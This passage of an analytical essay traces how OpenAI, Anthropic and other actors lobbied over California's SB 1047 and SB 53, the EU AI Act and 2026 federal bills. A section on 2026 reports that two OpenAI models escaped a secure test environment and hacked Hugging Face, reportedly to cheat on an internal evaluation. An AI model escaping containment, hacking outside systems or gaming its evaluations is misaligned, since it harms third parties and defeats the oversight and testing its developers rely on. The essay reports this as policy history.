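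The bill's text partly supports Meta's argument. The duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model on someone else's computer. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not enable a critical harm. A company that planned to publish its weights would have had to consider what malicious users could do with them, and might have had to keep them private if the risk was serious enough. Organisations with much less money at stake shared the concern. In a joint letter of 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) supported the aim of responsible AI but asked Wiener to change the bill so that it did not harm the open-source community.

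Meta's opposition to the bill contradicted little that the company had said in public, since its leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Google's opposition is harder to reconcile with its earlier public stance, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the statement in 2023, although it named no policy.

### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill "in its current form", but would if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed. If legislators made only some of them, Anthropic might or might not support the bill.

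Anthropic mainly objected to the state punishing companies before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for officials to write good rules. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It wanted the law to make companies publish a safety plan, tell the truth about it, and share liability if a catastrophe followed from a defect in the plan. Anthropic conceded that courts would not blame the maker of a laptop for a terrorist attack planned on it. But it argued that AI developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them, because a model, unlike a laptop, can learn to refuse.

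The obvious weakness of this kind of deterrence is that a penalty for mass death comes too late for the victims. A critic of the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation had made the same complaint on LessWrong. Deterrence also works badly on a company that does not believe in the danger. Anthropic counted this as an advantage, since sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they thought imaginary and would face the penalty if they were wrong.

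The committee passed an amended bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by the Action Fund's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, sets out the amendments, which replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty of "reasonable care" and removed the penalty of perjury for false certificates of compliance. Some opponents had claimed that developers would go to prison if their models caused harm, a claim Wiener called false and absurd.

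The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that the legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Done, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Drop most penalties that do not depend on actual harm | Mostly done, but the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm |
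| Weigh the quality of a company's safety plan when judging reasonable care | Done |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Done |
| Let companies decide what goes into their safety plans | Partly done; the bill still listed what a plan had to cover |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify customers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not done; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
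| Remove a catch-all category of critical harm | Not done |

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original" (Anthropic 2024). Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs but was "not certain of this". The company still worried about the agency's power over auditors, early court orders and overly broad protection for whistleblowers.

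People disagreed about whether Amodei's letter to Newsom supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten counted Anthropic as a supporter, while Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), published the day after the letter, listed the company among the opponents. The letter fell short of support, since Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill and instead laid out its pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision".

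Even so, two of his points were very useful to advocates because they came from a company that would have had to obey the law. He wrote that compliance would probably be feasible for companies like his, and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Anthropic was more critical of the bill in 2025, when it endorsed a lighter successor and complained in a statement on its website of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047.

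### OpenAI and Elon Musk

Also on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill and copied Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the bill's focus on developing frontier AI safely but objected to a state doing the regulating. He argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. He said states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff, and a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

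Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported. That was nearly right, because although Kwon named the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, he objected to who would be in charge and not to what developers would have to do. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", but Kwon had endorsed only the intent behind some provisions.

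Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle AI, but he doubted that it would. He said California would never have had its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He called the threat that companies would leave the state a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill applied to any company that offered services to Californians, wherever it was based.

OpenAI has a fair defence here, since a company can want federal licensing and still dislike 50 sets of state rules. Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency, not a state statute. He had also said he preferred an agency to rules written into law, because within a year "it will all be written wrong", as quoted in Windows Central's *Ex-OpenAI researchers claim Sam Altman's public support for AI regulation is a facade*.

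The defence would be stronger if OpenAI had pointed to a federal bill that did the same job. Kwon listed three bills that it supported, of which one gave congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing, and the third funded education in AI. As he described them, none put a safety duty on OpenAI. SB 1047 also stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it with something better at any time.

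Kwon proposed no amendments, although Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and gotten some. He thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with OpenAI over several months, but opposed the bill six days after a committee had softened it.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill, although his company xAI was competing with OpenAI and would have faced the same rules if it trained a covered model. Astral Codex Ten valued his endorsement because opponents were presenting the bill as an attack on progress by meddling Democrats, a charge hard to make against Musk. It gave much of the credit for the endorsement to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advised xAI on safety. Opponents had tried to discredit Hendrycks's lobbying by pointing to his interests in AI companies. He sold his stake in an AI safety firm and says he turned down $20 million of equity in xAI.

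### The former employees' letter

William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on its policy staff, had both resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. On 22 August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to the bill. Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, they wrote, and "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

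To support this, they cited Altman's testimony to the Senate and his statement, taken from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". They dismissed the federal bills on Kwon's list because none would stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, though they disagreed with some of the changes it had won.

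Their most important claim was that AI developers had already agreed to most of what the bill required, in their pledges to the White House and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The main difference, in their view, was that companies would have to show the public that they were keeping their word. This describes the parts about testing, security and published plans well, but it understates the rest. The White House pledges contained no annual audit, no deadline for reporting incidents, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no right for a state to sue.

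Companies cared about those additions, and the bill's opponents would have had less to object to if it had only turned existing promises into law. On 23 August, a coalition of trade groups including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that the bill still imposed "untenable liability risks" on developers despite the amendments.

An OpenAI spokesman replied, "We strongly disagree with the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047." Windows Central, which relayed the comment from Business Insider, gave no further explanation from the company. Saunders and Kokotajlo were right that OpenAI opposed the bill. Their wider suggestion, that Altman would oppose any real regulation, went beyond what one letter about one state bill could show. OpenAI could have refuted it by naming a binding rule for frontier models that it would support, but Kwon's letter named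 none.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. In May, only one senator had voted against a stricter version. The opposition campaign over the summer probably accounts for some of the eight additional votes against the bill, but the totals don't show which opponent persuaded those senators.

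Newsom had until the end of September to decide and used nearly all of it. On 29 September he vetoed the bill. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of where people used a model, such as in high-risk settings or critical decisions, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.
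- California needed a framework grounded in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." He also disagreed that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, which was close to what Kwon had just argued. Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

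Supporters found the veto message hard to take seriously. In a statement included in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Wiener said the message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He complained that the governor's office could have raised its criticisms while there was still time to change the text. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody in the debate had wanted stricter rules for small models. Opponents had demanded guarantees that small developers would stay exempt, and supporters had gladly given them.

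Newsom had a point about the threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing power threshold for covered models, but not the $100 million minimum cost. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law. Like Altman before him, Newsom preferred a threshold based on capability, but he did not propose a way to define one.

Astral Codex Ten offered a rough test of the claim that the bill would devastate the industry. The day before the veto, prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at about one in three. If investors expected serious damage, AI stocks should have risen after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. That is some evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, but it is weak evidence about start-ups, whose shares are not publicly traded.

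### How exposed the advocates were

In 2023, safety groups had wanted the labs to support their warnings and to stay at least neutral on a real bill. The warnings still had influence in 2024. Newsom accepted that catastrophic risk was a proper subject for state law, and even Kwon supported the goal of safe deployment. But the labs did not stay neutral. Of the seven companies that signed the first White House pledges, at least three lobbied against the bill, and Anthropic, the most sympathetic, gave only qualified approval after obtaining concessions.

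In 2023, Caleb Withers of CNAS had advised policymakers who doubted Altman to "call his bluff" by writing the rules he was asking for. Wiener came close to doing so, and this exposed an inconsistency between OpenAI's earlier requests and its position on the bill. It did not change the outcome, because most legislators were willing to vote for the bill whatever OpenAI thought, and the inconsistency mattered only if Newsom, who had the final say, cared about it. He did not mention OpenAI or its earlier requests.

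Advocates quoted the labs' 2023 statements, and Saunders and Kokotajlo based their letter on them. After the veto, Wiener noted that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks as real, and said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". But OpenAI also used the 2023 record. Kwon cited the White House pledges as one of the federal efforts that he said made a state law unnecessary. The advocates who had welcomed those pledges could answer that they had written at the time that law must follow.

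The advocates also had plenty of support that did not depend on the companies. The Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, listed supporters including more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions, and over 4,000 people who called the governor's office in September. It put support among California voters at 77 per cent. Astral Codex Ten reported 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. This support left the advocates less exposed than they might have been if they had spent 2023 talking only to the labs.

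Much of the heaviest opposition came from elsewhere, including Newsom's own party. In a 7 August letter to Wiener, posted on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that companies might incorporate in other places or "simply not release models in California". Eight members of Congress asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published another letter, acknowledging the amendments but still finding "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

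All of this happened before OpenAI's letter, in which Kwon cited Lofgren and Pelosi to support his case. The order matters for judging OpenAI's influence. The day after Kwon's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto and named Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, as sharing its concerns, but did not mention OpenAI. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition of trade associations and think tanks also cited the eight members' letter. Pelosi's opposition probably made a veto easier for a Democratic governor to defend than Altman's did.

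Venture capitalists were the bill's fiercest public opponents. In July, Fortune (2024) described the dispute as one between AI safety experts and some of the industry's top investors, and Wiener said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter with more than 100 start-ups, arguing that responsibility for misuse should fall on those who abuse a model, not on its developers. Andreessen Horowitz ran a campaign that Astral Codex Ten called confrontational and dishonest.

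The blog put more weight on private influence. It reported that the investor Ron Conway had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway had helped to organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to oppose it. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the losing side, and nobody has published a message or meeting record that ties the veto to a donor.

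Academics were split. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, which Hinton said took "a very sensible approach". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, argued in Fortune that its shutdown rule would badly damage open-source AI, but she misread the rule, which covered only models under a developer's own control. Members of Congress still cited her article, and Pelosi praised her as California's top AI academic. Neither the article nor the congressional statements mentioned that Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Of all the bill's opponents, she has the clearest visible link to Newsom: on the day of the veto, he announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI and listed her first.

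OpenAI may still have influenced the veto. It is a San Francisco company, it copied Newsom on its letter, and its opposition made it easier for him to say that the bill lacked support from those who understood the technology. He may also have heard from its executives in private. But his stated reasons differed from OpenAI's. He rejected the federal argument, and Kwon had not complained that the bill spared small models or ignored where people used a system. Both men favoured state laws on specific problems such as deepfakes, praised California's lead in AI and expressed some confidence in the federal AI Safety Institute, but Newsom's message and OpenAI's letter otherwise had little in common. On the public record, OpenAI was one of many opponents, and it came out against the bill late. If it had supported the bill, the veto would have been harder to explain, though Pelosi, the investors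 and the trade groups would still have wanted one.

Advocates' clearest losses came earlier, in the negotiations. Wiener gave up a new regulator and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, partly to satisfy Anthropic. Anthropic then sent the governor a cautiously favorable letter, but OpenAI opposed the weaker bill and the trade groups hardly changed their position. The concessions may still have been worth making, because some answered reasonable complaints and may have kept votes in the Assembly.

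Afterwards, Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, suggested splitting it into smaller measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Astral Codex Ten doubted that opponents who had ignored one set of concessions would accept another. Newsom's working group later recommended a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

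## How the labs' calls compare with their record on binding rules

The former employees who wrote to Newsom in August 2024 thought OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 showed that Altman's calls for regulation meant little. OpenAI said then, and has said since, that it wanted federal rules all along. One bill is too little evidence to settle the dispute, but OpenAI has taken positions on many other rules since 2022, and Anthropic has often taken a different side.

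### What a call for regulation predicts

Altman called for licensing in 2023, but he could have done so whether or not OpenAI would accept a law. Listeners can learn from such a call only to the extent that firms that mean it make it more often than firms that do not.

An example with invented figures shows how small the effect can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI firms are willing to back a workable binding bill, meaning one that puts real duties on them that a regulator could enforce, and half are unwilling. Of the willing firms, 90 per cent call for regulation. So do 70 per cent of the unwilling firms, because it makes them look responsible. A legislature then takes up a particular bill. Suppose that 40 per cent of the willing firms oppose it, because it is poorly drafted or because they want another level of government to act, and that 90 per cent of the unwilling firms oppose it.

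| | Willing firms | Unwilling firms | Share that is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Call for regulation | 450 | 350 | 56% |
| Call for regulation, then oppose the bill | 180 | 315 | 36% |
| Call for regulation, then do not oppose the bill | 270 | 35 | 89% |

A call for regulation adds only six points to the chance that a firm would back a workable bill. Opposing the bill then lowers that chance to below where it started, but 36 per cent of the firms that did both would still have backed a workable one. Not opposing the bill is the strongest evidence of willingness here, because few unwilling firms would let a real bill go unopposed.

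The result depends heavily on the assumption that 70 per cent of unwilling firms would call for regulation. If only 10 per cent did, the call alone would raise the figure to 90 per cent. The share might be that low if a call angered a firm's investors or a government that disliked regulation.

If the same firm opposed another bill, the figure would fall to about 20 per cent, but only if its reasons for opposing the two bills were unrelated. When a firm fights two state bills because it wants Congress to act, we learn little from the second fight. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a company's usual reason does not apply.

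### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is one of those cases, because it is a single law for every member state. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Most of OpenAI's lobbying took place in 2022, before it released ChatGPT.

Early drafts of the Act put the strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would fall into that class by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper asking for changes:

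- The Act should not treat GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, as high risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought a separate duty to label AI content was enough.
- Minor uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to choose from, should not count as high risk.
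- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment beforehand.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so it is unclear from the documents how much OpenAI influenced the outcome.

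Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but would not accept them as a legal minimum. Perrigo did not report that anyone had proposed exactly that to OpenAI. But the white paper described the company's safeguards at length and appeared to suggest that they should be enough to keep its products out of the high-risk class.

OpenAI replied that it had commented on a draft at policymakers' request and that the Act had since changed a great deal. Its position was also close to Altman's later testimony that existing products should not need a licence. But in the same month as that hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, before saying that it had no plans to leave. The EU documents show OpenAI resisting strict duties on products it already had,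 and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute later said the same of its American proposals. A wish to avoid a patchwork of laws does not explain its resistance in the EU.

### The 2025 campaign against separate state rules

Altman testified again at a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, this time about competition with China. Asked how close China was, he said the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" to stay ahead. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. She acknowledged that the subject of the hearing partly explained the difference.

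Almost any company would say it favours sensible regulation, so the phrase shows very little about a company's position. The condition that regulation must not slow the industry shows more, because a licence slows any developer that has to wait for one. Altman told senators in 2023 that a new agency might let China get ahead, but he raised that risk as one drawback of a plan he was proposing, whereas two years later it was his main point.

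In the summer of 2025, federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, suffered a heavy defeat. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Six weeks later OpenAI asked California to limit its own rules. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August. In that letter, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that the state treat a frontier developer as complying with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

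1. Sign a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
2. Make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI already had one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models.

The letter contains a good argument for the proposal. Some tests need classified information and national security expertise that a state does not have, and repeating the same work for several governments would waste money. But OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary, and under the proposal such an agreement could have satisfied a binding state law. Lehane did not say what would happen if a company ended its agreement or the agency stopped testing.

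In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called this "regulatory arbitrage" and thought it was aimed at Wiener's new bill, SB 53. A safe harbor protects a company from one law if it meets another standard. Lehane never named SB 53, but it was the main frontier safety bill before the legislature at the time. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork drawn from some 1,000 state bills and again asked for harmonised rules.

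Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). The law requires AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and explain how they protect their models from theft. They must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026).

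Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and would have had the same duties under the bill, and a patchwork of state laws would have cost both of them money. OpenAI therefore did not have to oppose it. But Anthropic conceded fairly little by supporting SB 53, which was close to what it had proposed in place of SB 1047, so its support does not show that it would accept a stricter law.

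### Political spending

In the same month as Lehane's letter, investors and technology executives started Leading the Future, a network of political committees. The group says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending money in at least 48 congressional races, according to *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026).

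OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity, and the company did not decide how to spend their money. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework, which is close to OpenAI's position. But a $25 million donation is stronger evidence of someone's priorities than a speech, and this one came from one of the people who run OpenAI.

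The clearest conflict was in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. A few weeks later, Lehane praised the law on OpenAI's website. Brockman then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This suggests staff can sometimes hold a lab's leaders to its public position.

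Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such preemption "too blunt", Reuters reported. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections, including $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published the figures, but many of the winners held safe seats.

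Anthropic's donations are better evidence of its support for regulation than its statements are, because they help elect legislators who may write laws that Anthropic will have to obey. They don't prove that it would accept any particular law. Forty million dollars is a modest sum for a company preparing one of the largest share offerings ever, and strict rules could also burden its rivals. NDTV Profit described both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money".

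It is also hard to tell what either side gained from its spending. Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican whom Leading the Future supported with more than $2 million of advertising, publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach to the states. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building a federal framework on the "emerging consensus" in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, posted on 15 July, Lehane (2026) called this "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws, which Congress could later turn into a national standard. He said the state laws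 should all include published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

He also said states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, and he warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that made state laws diverge. Companies would therefore face state audits and disclosure duties, but no state could test a model and block its release.

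Later in July OpenAI learned that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. On 21 August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents and have stronger cybersecurity during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" around established firms but might also be necessary.

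Unless California lowered the threshold, the rules would burden few of OpenAI's competitors, because SB 53 covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A more serious doubt is whether the request would have cost OpenAI much, since the attack had already forced it to build monitoring and security of this kind, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring the same from its large rivals would make them pay too. The request was still a real change for a company that had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

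On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) linked the request to the incidents with OpenAI's own agents. In the announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI systems speeding up AI research required "more than voluntary commitments". He wanted common testing, independent assessments, strong security and clear rules for reporting incidents. The duties would fall on a few well-resourced labs and not on start-ups. Governments would also agree on safety standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

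This was more detailed than Altman's three proposals of 2023, but weaker in that Lehane did not call for licensing. He also wrote that companies should support bills that raise the safety bar even when they are "not exactly what we would have designed", though OpenAI had not supported SB 1047.

The same post endorsed four California bills. The table uses Lehane's descriptions of them.

| Bill | What it would do | Who has the main duties |
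|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks | The assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register, be independent and meet transparency rules | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Chatbot companies, probably including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards | Gene-synthesis firms and equipment makers |

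Of the four bills, only SB 1119 would clearly regulate what OpenAI sells. OpenAI had already written to Newsom in support of that bill on 28 August, in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). SB 813 and AB 1405 would usefully help create the auditors that a future law might require labs to use, but a lab can support both without accepting an audit. All four bills had passed the legislature before the September post, so the most that endorsement could do was help persuade Newsom to sign them.

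OpenAI went further a week later, when Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. Altman had proposed independent audits to the Senate more than three years earlier. This was also the first time in this record that OpenAI had backed a binding federal duty on its own frontier models while the bill was still before Congress.

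The bill had little chance of passing quickly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of the month, Brockman signed a voluntary White House safety accord on OpenAI's behalf. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" (quoted in Associated Press, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026). Lehane had made much the same point in September, writing that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them.

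In November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on China's access to AI chips. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, noted that Anthropic had already publicly supported all three bills involved. Most of the obligations would fall on chip companies and equipment makers, so OpenAI was again backing binding rules that mainly affect other firms.

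### Consistency, strategy or a change of mind

OpenAI's explanation is that it has always wanted federal rules and objects to a patchwork of state laws. Much supports this explanation. Altman asked for a federal agency in 2023. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI wrote that it had "been clear about our support for federal regulation", and it has said every year since that the federal government should lead. Many people with no connection to OpenAI also think national security testing should be a federal responsibility.

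A patchwork of state laws also causes problems. State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, giving a good example of how laws can clash. Some online safety rules require a company to verify users' ages while restricting its collection of the personal information needed to do so. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast noted that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

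The explanation works less well for frontier safety laws. Most of those 131 laws dealt with other subjects, and by July 2026 Lehane could name only three states with frontier safety laws, which he described as aligned. The patchwork that OpenAI feared in 2025 had not appeared among these laws, although its lobbying may have helped keep them similar. A patchwork also can't explain its objections to the EU's draft, or a request that California accept voluntary agreements in place of its own rules. OpenAI now says it "has supported" SB 53 without mentioning that it lobbied against the bill.

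People who suspect that OpenAI's calls for regulation are strategic think it supports rules when they burden it little, are popular or are unavoidable. This fits the fact that OpenAI praised SB 53 after the bill had become law and endorsed three California bills that mainly bind other firms. It fits less well with OpenAI's support for SB 1119 and federal audits, both of which would constrain OpenAI itself. The suspicion is also hard to disprove, because critics can say that OpenAI opposes a rule to save money or supports it because it would cost rivals more.

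OpenAI might also have changed its mind as the danger became clearer. Lehane wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills and was "now supporting after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This admission is more credible than a claim to have been right all along. The Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI direct experience of a risk that Altman had only described in 2023.

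But the attack cannot explain everything, because OpenAI had already accepted state safety laws and independent audits by 15 July, before it knew that its models were responsible. Its later requests, for monitoring during training and for rules on slowing development, are more plausibly a response to the incidents. Even so, their timing fits both a company that has just learned how dangerous its models are and one that wants to reassure regulators and investors after a scandal.

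We would learn more from how OpenAI acts on a strict federal bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It therefore offered OpenAI federal rules together with relief from state ones. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and the new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build new models.

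If OpenAI supports that version, critics will find it hard to call its earlier requests a strategy for avoiding stricter laws. If it opposes the bill, we will learn less, because a company that sincerely wants uniform rules would also object to a federal floor that lets states go further.

At the panel Keith covered, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should find the strongest protections the states have passed and match them in national law. His proposal would distinguish companies whose real objection is to the patchwork of state laws, which should accept strict rules that are the same everywhere, from those that mainly want weaker rules, which would resist them. By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text of her new bill, so OpenAI had not yet had to choose between accepting and resisting such rules.

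## Whether voluntary pledges delayed binding law or prepared it

While Congress debated the FRONTIER Act in 2026, the labs' main federal safety obligations were still their own voluntary pledges. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien had asked whether the White House commitments would lead to regulation or block it. Some feared the pledges would ease the pressure on legislators and let companies decide what counted as safe. Others hoped companies would work out sensible rules in practice, which legislators could then write into law.

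### How a modest promise can stop a law

Economists studied the blocking effect long before the AI pledges, mostly in environmental policy. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, adapted a model of how an established firm keeps rivals out of its market. In their version, consumers decide whether to enter politics and campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so firms can deter consumers by voluntarily treating them better than they have to, to the point where a law is no longer worth the trouble.

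Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would prevent $100 million of harm and that the campaign to pass it would cost the public $30 million. If the campaign succeeds, the public ends up with a net benefit of $70 million, whatever the firms have already done.

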